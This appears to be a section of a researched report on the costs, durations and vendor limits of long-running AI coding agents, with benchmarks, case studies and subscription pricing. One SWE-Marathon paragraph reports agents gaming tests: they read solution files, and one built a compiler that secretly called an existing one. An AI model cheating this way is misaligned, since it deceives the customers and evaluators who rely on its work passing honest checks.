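Asana, which makes project management software, used Codex to replace Enzyme, an outdated library for testing its web pages. Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) puts the cost at about $11,000 for the models and $1,000 for infrastructure. Up to four agents worked at once, each on a different directory, during the day and overnight. The whole prompt was a five-sentence goal command.

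Asana's engineers checked on the agents every morning and evening, reviewed their progress and opened pull requests. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that an engineer reviewed every proposed change. The $12,000 doesn't include the project's engineering time of about a week and a half, which would add roughly $8,700 for an engineer who costs $300,000 a year.

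People had to step in most often because of problems with Asana's own tools. One automated code check occasionally took more than ten minutes, and some results differed between the agents' machines and the company's build system. Asana also tried more elaborate methods, including tracked tickets, a running notes file and subagents, but almost all of them made the results worse. This is a counterexample to the vendors' advice on written notes, although Asana's code already contained many finished examples for the agents to copy.

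OpenAI and Asana compare the $12,000 with an estimate of about $6 million and five years for doing the work by hand. Dan Ubilla, who leads developer productivity at Asana, explained the estimate to Gergely in *We need to talk about migrations with AI*. Asana had more than 4,000 files to convert and had already finished about a quarter of them. The rest was low priority and would probably have taken five years, with engineers working on it only when they found time. Asana calculated the $6 million by multiplying a generous time per file by the 3,000 or more remaining files and by an engineer's hourly rate.

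Gergely considers the $6 million an overestimate, partly because people get faster as they convert more files. The actual spending is a more reliable figure, at about $4 a file excluding the engineers' time. But it comes from the customer, in an article that was part of a partnership with OpenAI.

### Other long jobs

Rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language cost far more. According to Gergely, the rewrite took two weeks and $165,000 in model use. Anthropic, which employs Bun's co-founder, says the new version passed the whole existing test suite before the team adopted it. The team then found 19 bugs that the old version did not have, and has since fixed them all.

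Some long runs cost much less. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

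The longest run in that article lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. It apparently failed, since it was an attempt at one of the largest programs and no model fully rebuilt any of those. It may have come close, because models that fail typically pass at least 90% of the tests.

| Work | Time | Cost | Cost per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average developer using Claude Code | One day of use | $13 | $13 | Not applicable |
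| Longest MirrorCode run | 19 days | $2,600 | $137 | Apparently incomplete |
| gotree rebuild | 14 hours | $251 | $430 if continued for a full day | Complete |
| Asana's migration | Two weeks, up to four agents | $12,000 | $860 | Complete, with human review |
| Bun's migration | About two weeks | $165,000 | $11,800 | Complete, with later repairs |

The cost per day varies almost a hundredfold among the four long jobs, so a run's duration is a poor predictor of its total cost. Much of the difference probably comes from how many agents worked at once, how large their conversations grew and which model they used.

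### SWE-Marathon

These examples are mostly successes that a company chose to publish. Benchmarks also record failures. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large jobs, such as writing a C compiler or building a working copy of the chat service Slack. They estimated that each job would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had 2 to 10 hours, depending on the job, but weren't told the limit, so they couldn't plan around it.

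Each job has hidden tests. For the Slack copy, automated tests first check the backend. A second AI agent then opens the program in a browser, logs in, creates channels and posts messages. The agent being tested gets credit only if its work passes both stages. The researchers gave each of 13 combinations of model and harness five attempts at each job, for a total of 1,300 attempts.

In *SWE-Marathon*, a mid-2026 conference talk, Desai (2026) reported a best success rate of 26%, for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and an average of 31 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 in Codex cost far less and succeeded 12% of the time. The paper gives an average of 27.2 million tokens and reports only that no combination of model and agent exceeded a 30% success rate. The conference organiser's written version, AI Engineer's *SWE-Marathon* (2026), also notes that the talk's figures differ from the paper's.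 They may differ because the talk covered about 1,400 attempts.

The 26% figure is now out of date. The public leaderboard has changed since Desai's talk was recorded, according to the organiser's page for the talk, and the tests were run before models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out.

A few enormous attempts pull up the average of 31 million tokens. The median attempt in the paper used 7.6 million, and one used 877 million. Models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens. Most of the rest came from rereading, which OpenAI's 13-million-token total for its 25-hour test probably leaves out. In one nine-hour attempt from the talk, the agent used 356 million tokens over 844 steps, or more than 400,000 a step.

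#### More tokens, no more success

Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each job by how many tokens they used. The lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the highest fifth 8.3%. With about 260 attempts in each group, that is roughly 29 successes against 22, a difference small enough to be chance. This doesn't show that long attempts do worse, but there is no sign that they do better.

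The comparison accounts for some jobs being harder than others, but agents that are stuck also keep using tokens. Failed attempts to convert a robotics program typically used 9 million tokens, while successful ones used 2.2 million. In a search for similarities between biological networks, failed and successful attempts both used about 19 million.

Many long attempts contained repeated work. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate was 41.9% for attempts with the shortest streaks of identical calls and 3.2% for those with the longest. A harness that stopped runs after such streaks would catch a stuck agent sooner than a limit on total tokens would.

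More time might have saved some attempts. The researchers found a clear cause for 526 failures, and in 31% of them the agent had run out of time. But 63 of the 83 timeouts they examined closely came from a harness called Terminus 2, in which 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier one. The most common problem, in 42% of the failures, was code that didn't work. In all but two of the 526 cases, the agent could plausibly have found the fault by testing its work better before submitting it.

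Agents can also spend extra time looking for ways to avoid doing the task. In 13.8% of attempts, an agent tried at least one shortcut, such as reading a solution file. One agent wrote a compiler that secretly called an existing compiler. The researchers caught 132 cheats that agents submitted, but acknowledge that others may have left no trace. A customer with weaker tests might have accepted some of that work.

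#### Building on earlier work

A newer test measures whether agents can keep extending their own code. Each of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (Lin 2026) is a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests, each of which would be several hours of work. The agent starts each request from the code it wrote for the previous one, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The best of nine leading models solved 18.5% of the tasks in November 2026, and 38 tasks were not solved by any of the nine.

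An agent with such a low rate can still do well on single requests. If it completes each request 84.5% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it will complete all ten requests in a chain only about 18.5% of the time. A customer who checks the code after every request can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

### Larger budgets for the same agent

Comparisons between models don't show how much a larger token budget improves results, because a better model may need fewer tokens. On one coding test by Snorkel AI (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, Claude Opus 5's output cost an average of $1.80, compared with $3.43 for the older Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 5 passed about 40% more of the functional tests, at a lower effort setting. On a different Snorkel AI test, of office and professional tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 43.4%, but Kimi produced 8.5 million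 output tokens and Opus produced 21.5 million.

A third test comes closer to changing only the budget because it includes GPT-6 Astra at two effort settings. It tracks code quality across 36 growing projects, which Snorkel AI divides into 196 checkpoints.

| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Medium effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per checkpoint | $1.33 | $3.87 |
| Checkpoints solved, on the measure used for ranking | 29.1% | 31.6% |
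| Checkpoints solved, on the strictest measure | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Code bloat | 0.701 | 0.559 |

At medium effort, the model solved 57 checkpoints at an average of about $4.60 each. The higher setting solved five more for about $500 more in total, or about $100 for each extra checkpoint. By that measure, returns had flattened well before the highest setting. But the extra spending also produced less bloated code, which could save money later. The two runs used different versions of Codex, so part of the difference may come from the software.

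Research agents showed a similar pattern, with reports improving more slowly after about nine rounds of expansion. Progress also slowed over days in an earlier Airbnb project that used AI to move 3,500 test files away from Enzyme. According to Gergely, the system retried each file until the new tests worked, and converted 75% of the files in four hours. Airbnb then improved the system, and four more days of running brought the total to 97%. Engineers finished the last 3% in a week, with AI help.

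Airbnb got far less for each extra hour, but stopping the migration at 75% would have left it maintaining two testing systems. Whether to stop when returns diminish depends on how useful a partial result is. A report with 40 good sources is useful without a 41st, but a migration saves little until the old library is gone.

### Paying an agent to wait

Some long sessions use many tokens without doing any work. Relux Works examined its archive of 3,808 Codex sessions from July to September 2026, which used 59.2 billion input tokens. The 52 sessions that used goal mode accounted for half of those tokens, averaging about 570 million per session, compared with 8 million for the others.

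The company traced part of this to the way agents waited for builds, tests or other agents. An agent polled each job, repeatedly checking whether it had finished instead of sleeping until it had, and reread the entire conversation with each check. Goal mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after it stopped, and counted the model as waiting only if it had checked on a running process. Most models had no tool for pausing, so they kept polling.

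In one session, goal mode restarted the main agent 173 times in 48 minutes while it waited for its subagents, and each time the model reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. The restarts ended only when the model's provider refused further requests. Codex's safeguard against continuations without a tool call probably didn't help, because each check on the subagents is a tool call.

An hour of waiting used between 83 and 188 million input tokens. Relux Works estimates that half a million would have been enough. About 98% of the archive's input came from the cache. At the list prices used above, the hour would cost roughly $100 to $225, compared with about 60 cents for half a million tokens. Relux Works had a $200 subscription, so the waiting used up its allowance instead. It ran out of its weekly allowance 15 times over the summer, typically within 23 hours of the window opening.

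This data comes from one firm's unpublished logs and covers Codex version 0.154. The firm probably used goal mode for its biggest jobs, so much of the difference between the two groups may come from real work. Still, the firm describes a specific cause, and GPT-6 Astra already had a pause tool by default. For other models, Relux Works recommends turning the tool on, waiting for all subagents with a single call and giving every goal a budget.

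### The falling cost of a solved task

Long runs can be expensive, but newer models often cost less for the same result. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical workloads.

The cost per solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it falls when attempts get cheaper or succeed more often. If an attempt costs $40 and succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $200. A new model that halves the cost of an attempt and succeeds 45% of the time would cut that by 78%, to about $44. Long tasks have more room for such savings because agents still fail many of them. On a task that a model already solves 95% of the time, better reliability can save at most 5%.

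Anthropic chose the benchmark, but an outside test also found a large drop in cost. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 57 of 63 runs for $146. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 for $75, about half as much per success. The median run time also fell, from 6.8 minutes to 5.4. The two models have the same list price, so the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or reading more of them from the cache.

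A cheaper class of model can also nearly match a more expensive one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on Cursor's coding benchmark at half the cost per task.

A new model can cost less or more to run than an older one. On MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks. These figures include spending on tasks the model failed to solve, so GPT-5.5 may have cost more partly because it kept working on programs that GPT-5 would have abandoned.

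## What pushes default budgets up, and what pushes them down?

How long a vendor wants its agents to run depends largely on who pays for the extra work. Under a flat subscription, the customer pays the same amount every month, while each additional step adds to the vendor's computing costs. Under usage billing, the customer pays for every token, even if the work is useless, so longer runs bring the vendor more revenue.

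The 160-step run in the earlier example costs about $80 at list prices. Someone with a $200 monthly subscription could start three such runs in a month, if the plan's allowance permitted, and get $240 worth of model use. A pay-as-you-go customer would owe $240 for the same number of runs, even if the agent had spent them all repeating a failed test. A vendor's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but Engadget's *Claude AI* notes that unrestricted heavy users can cost an AI company thousands of dollars.

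Subscriptions often include usage worth more than their price. Bingojr (2026), in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*, complained that Cursor had stopped showing individual subscribers their usage in dollars. Kevin Neilson replied for Cursor that the dollar amounts had confused people because they were often higher than the price of the plan.

### How subscription allowances changed

Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025 partly because some users ran Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7", according to its July announcement, quoted in Willison (2025). The announcement said one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic expected the limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also blamed account sharing and the resale of access, and planned to start the weekly limits on 28 August, alongside the existing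 five-hour limits.

Most subscribers to the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4, but only 24 to 40 hours of the more capable Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet allowance was enough to run one agent around the clock, or nearly three at the upper end. An agent that used Opus continuously would have run out within two days.

#### Computing power

In March 2026 Anthropic made Claude's five-hour usage allowance run down faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, when demand was highest. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* quotes Anthropic's estimate that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Anthropic advised people with "token-intensive background jobs" to move them to quieter hours.

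Anthropic dropped the peak-hour reduction in May and doubled Claude Code's five-hour allowance on most paid plans. Its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, attributes this to new computing capacity, including all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. This is the clearest documented case of a vendor raising an allowance because it had more computers.

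Doubling the five-hour allowance doesn't double the work a subscriber can do in a week if the weekly allowance stays the same. If the weekly allowance had covered eight full windows, it would now cover four. Anthropic soon raised the weekly allowance too, by 50% from 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026), which would have brought the number back up to six. The increase was temporary, and after an extension Anthropic planned to end it on 19 August. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, then reported a permanent 25% rise from 14 September. If Anthropic measured that rise against the standard allowance, the new weekly allowance was a quarter larger than in early May but a sixth smaller than during the promotion.

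But Anthropic cut allowances for its most demanding model. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could use only half their limits on Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay developer prices. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable from subscriptions, and acknowledged that it had struggled to manage demand. The Max plan still has a separate weekly limit for Fable, according to Anthropic, so a general increase in limits may not help someone who uses that model for long jobs.

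#### OpenAI's reversals

OpenAI has used Codex allowances to promote its products. In February 2026 it doubled the limits on paid plans for two months to celebrate the Codex app, as CIOL's *OpenAI Raises Codex Limits as AI Agents Move Into Daily Development* (2026) reported.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a $100 plan with five times the Codex use of the $20 Plus plan, and recommended it for longer sessions. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also "rebalancing" Plus to support more sessions across the week instead of longer ones in a single day.

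For several weeks over the summer OpenAI had only a weekly cap, then it restored the five-hour limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, said new and casual users often exceeded their weekly limit by accident and were confused, Android Authority reported. A shorter limit can therefore keep an agent from using up a user's weekly allowance in an afternoon. It also spreads demand on OpenAI's servers, though Sottiaux didn't give that as a reason.

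In September OpenAI announced that it would halve the Codex allowance on its $200 plan from 30 October. It cancelled the cut and raised allowances instead. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, allowances doubled on the $100 and $500 plans, while on the $200 plan only subscribers with a lower allowance got an increase, to match the plan's other subscribers. It also warns that a larger allowance doesn't guarantee twice as many completed tasks. OpenAI doesn't publish absolute figures for each plan, so customers can't convert the increase into hours of work.

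An allowance can also shrink without an announced cut. In November, OpenAI fixed an error that had made some requests to its newest models use up too little of a subscriber's allowance. Gupta (2026) notes in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price.

#### Late 2026

Of the individual plans, the most expensive have the fewest interruptions.

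| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Max | $100 | Yes | Yes, and a separate one for Fable |
| Claude Ultra, verified accounts | $200 | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100 or $200 | None in August 2026 | Yes |

OpenAI follows the same pattern for businesses. Its Standard seats have a five-hour limit and its Premium seats don't, according to *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The Pro row is less certain than the others because OpenAI's November page mentions a "shorter usage window" without specifying which plans have one.

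Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts but left the price and the weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). An agent on such an account can now use the whole week's allowance without a pause, but it can't do more work in total.

### The move to usage billing

Since 1 June 2026, GitHub has charged for Copilot by the token, at each model's developer price, instead of by the request. GitHub (2026) explained that "a quick chat question and a multi-hour autonomous coding session" could cost the user the same under the old pricing, and that it had absorbed much of the difference, which it called "no longer sustainable". A $10 subscription now includes $10 of credits a month, enough for one run of about 46 steps in the earlier example.

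GitHub promised to relax its usage limits once the new billing began, because it would have less need to restrict heavy users. But it also removed the option for customers to continue on a cheaper model after running out of requests. Now the run stops unless the customer has more credits and any budget set by an administrator allows the spending. Companies can set these budgets for the whole enterprise, a cost centre or an individual user.

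A year earlier, in 2025, Cursor had replaced the fixed number of requests on its individual plans with limits on how much people could use in a given period. A reply in the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan* acknowledged that people who used background agents would probably reach these limits quickly, and presented the more expensive Ultra plan as the solution. Cursor also moved most of its customers to usage-based billing that year, according to *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026).

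Anthropic tried to apply usage billing specifically to automated work. In May 2026 it announced that programs built with its Agent SDK, Claude Code runs started by scripts, and other companies' apps would stop drawing on subscription allowances on 15 June. Subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit, starting at $20 for Pro, and pay developer prices once it ran out. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said in April that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic pauses token-based pricing for Claude Agent SDK* (2026).

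Anthropic paused the plan just before it was due to start, saying it wanted the plan to better fit how people use their subscriptions. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's upcoming share listing and competition from OpenAI also mattered. Those are the outlet's inferences, but they fit the timing.

### Companies that overspent

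Usage billing moved the risk to customers, and some were unprepared. Uber's technology chief said the company gave Claude Code to about 5,000 engineers and used up its 2026 AI budget by April, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Cost Crisis Emerges as Claude Usage and Agentic Coding Bills Spiral*. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. Employees can ask for more, and Uber decides case by case.

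Uber's cap is six to ten times Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 per developer, so it is generous for everyday use but would restrict a very long job. Asana's migration used about $11,000 of model time in two weeks, more than seven months of one Uber employee's allowance for one tool.

Android Authority, citing Axios, reports that an unnamed company spent roughly $500 million on Claude after failing to restrict its use. Without the company's name or an account of what its agents did, the report is hard to confirm, and it is unclear whether long runs caused the spending.

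Some companies had encouraged waste. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes a ranking that a Meta employee built of the company's heaviest AI users. People competed for titles by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person accounted for about 280 billion. The ranking disappeared two days after the press reported the spending.

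Huang and colleagues spoke with people at more than 50 companies and found that most now cap spending, at widely different levels:

- An American aerospace manufacturer allows $250 a month per employee. When it introduced the cap, some heavy users reached it in four days.
- A large pharmaceutical company allows $500.
- Workday and Stripe allow about $2,000.
- A cybersecurity company sets $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, but going over only prompts a conversation with a manager.
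- An airline sets token budgets by project, according to the revenue it expects the project to bring in.

Only the airline's method is close to a budget for a job, since the others limit what a person spends in a month.

Huang and colleagues think the headlines about overspending are exaggerated. At many of the companies they spoke with, most employees don't come near their cap, and they blame the famous cases on poor incentives and lax oversight. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, and its sample of companies isn't random. Still, the figures they cite from Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, also show that heavy spending is concentrated in a few companies. The median Ramp customer spends $136 a year per employee on AI, while a customer at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000.

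### Do customers leave because of limits?

Cost has made some companies reconsider a product. Constantin, citing The Information, reports that the drug company Sanofi faced a Cursor renewal at about five times the previous year's price. Sanofi's chief digital officer said the company might not renew because Claude Code offered a better deal. An IT consulting firm that had paid Cursor $200,000 for 800 licences was quoted about $1.5 million to renew and negotiated that down to $250,000. Anthropic has also lost business over cost. According to BeInCrypto, which cites Fortune, a Microsoft division planned to end most of its engineers' access to Claude Code on 30 June.

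These customers' objections to the bill don't show that people leave when an agent stops too soon. There is less direct evidence on allowances. In *ChatGPT Pro usage limits have dropped significantly*, a subscriber estimated that ChatGPT Pro provided about 700 million tokens a week, while a colleague's $100 Claude plan provided about 1.5 billion. The subscriber preferred ChatGPT's interface and acknowledged that the two companies may count tokens differently. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how many people switch.

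The vendors' behaviour is better evidence. Clubic's *OpenAI renonce à réduire l’usage de ChatGPT Pro et double les limites* attributes OpenAI's October reversal to subscribers' reactions. OpenAI had already offered existing subscribers a one-time credit of $2,500, more than a year's payments on the $200 plan, to soften the cut. In June it had let Codex users save a rate-limit reset for later and earn more resets by inviting friends, which The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars with flexible rate-limit resets* described as a move against Anthropic. Companies that compete this way evidently believe allowances affect which product people choose, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on cancellations.

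### Safety, law and insurance

As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have publicly cited a safety incident, a law, a technical standard or an insurer as the reason for a default cap on a run. Vendors may have private reasons, but their published reasons are practical, such as stopping runaway loops or freeing slots held by abandoned subagents.

Safety concerns have led to controls on what agents can do and who can use them, rather than on how long they run. In one week of August, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long their coding agents could work unattended and added a prompt that controls what the agent can reach, according to Moore's *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*. The Decoder reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

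This division of labour may be sensible, since a limit on run length does little to prevent a single harmful action. Such a limit would help more against harm that builds up over many steps, but no regulator or insurer seems to have made a vendor adopt one for that reason.

### Three expectations

#### Per-run limits will disappear

Cursor has removed its limit on tool calls, and Anthropic has removed its cap on the number of subagents a session can start. Both limits interrupted useful work, and vendors can control their costs without deciding how long one job should take. A weekly allowance limits the total cost of each subscriber, while usage billing makes the customer pay for what they use.

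None of the vendors seems to have predicted outright that such limits will disappear. GitHub comes closest, arguing that usage billing reduces the need to restrict heavy users. But Claude Code still limits how many subagents can run at once, and Cloudflare introduced its 24-hour limit as recently as June. OpenAI's return to a five-hour window for Plus is weaker evidence that limits will last, because it applies to an account rather than a run.

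#### Limits will return as money

Moore argues that an agent that is triggered by events and keeps a goal for days needs a spending limit, and criticises vendors for shipping "the long-running part first". Huang and colleagues expect company budgets to remain in place. Willison (2026) calls Uber's cap "a rational policy response to over-spending". He calculates that an engineer using two tools could still spend $36,000 a year under the cap.

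A spending limit covers subagents and expensive models in one figure, in a unit finance departments already use. Some products can already stop a single session at a set amount, but they don't set a limit by default. Huang and Willison write about caps that employers choose, mostly per person per month. A vendor that earns money on every token has little reason to stop a paying customer's agent unless asked.

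The amount would also be hard to choose. A $5 default would have covered Avilla's market brief, which cost $1.83, but would have stopped Epoch AI's $251 rebuild of gotree almost at once. A vendor could instead pause the run and ask the user whether to continue, but an agent working overnight would then wait until morning.

#### Faster, cheaper models will make limits rarely matter

Most runs already end long before any limit, and the cost of a solved task has been falling quickly. If a job that once used an entire five-hour allowance needs only a fifth of it, the user may never notice the allowance. The Decoder used similar reasoning when it suggested that Anthropic might wait for cheaper tokens before changing its billing, but no vendor or analyst named here predicts that limits will stop mattering.

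But people give better models more work. Anthropic doubled an allowance in May and was rationing Fable by July. Under30CEO's *AI Pricing Shock* relays a report that Elon Musk called Grok Bot, an agent included in a $30 subscription, too expensive to run for the revenue it earned. Musk was replying to users who had suddenly reached their weekly limits, less than three weeks after the agent was added to that plan. A Cursor staff member called the jump in their usage meters a fault, but neither Cursor nor Grok Bot's maker has said whether a bug or a policy change caused it.

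Faster modes can also use up an allowance sooner. According to Clubic, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra generates text up to eight times as fast as the standard mode and uses the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate. If that rate applies to each token, an agent generating text continuously at full speed would exhaust its allowance 64 times as fast, so an allowance that lasts 16 hours in standard mode would last 15 minutes.
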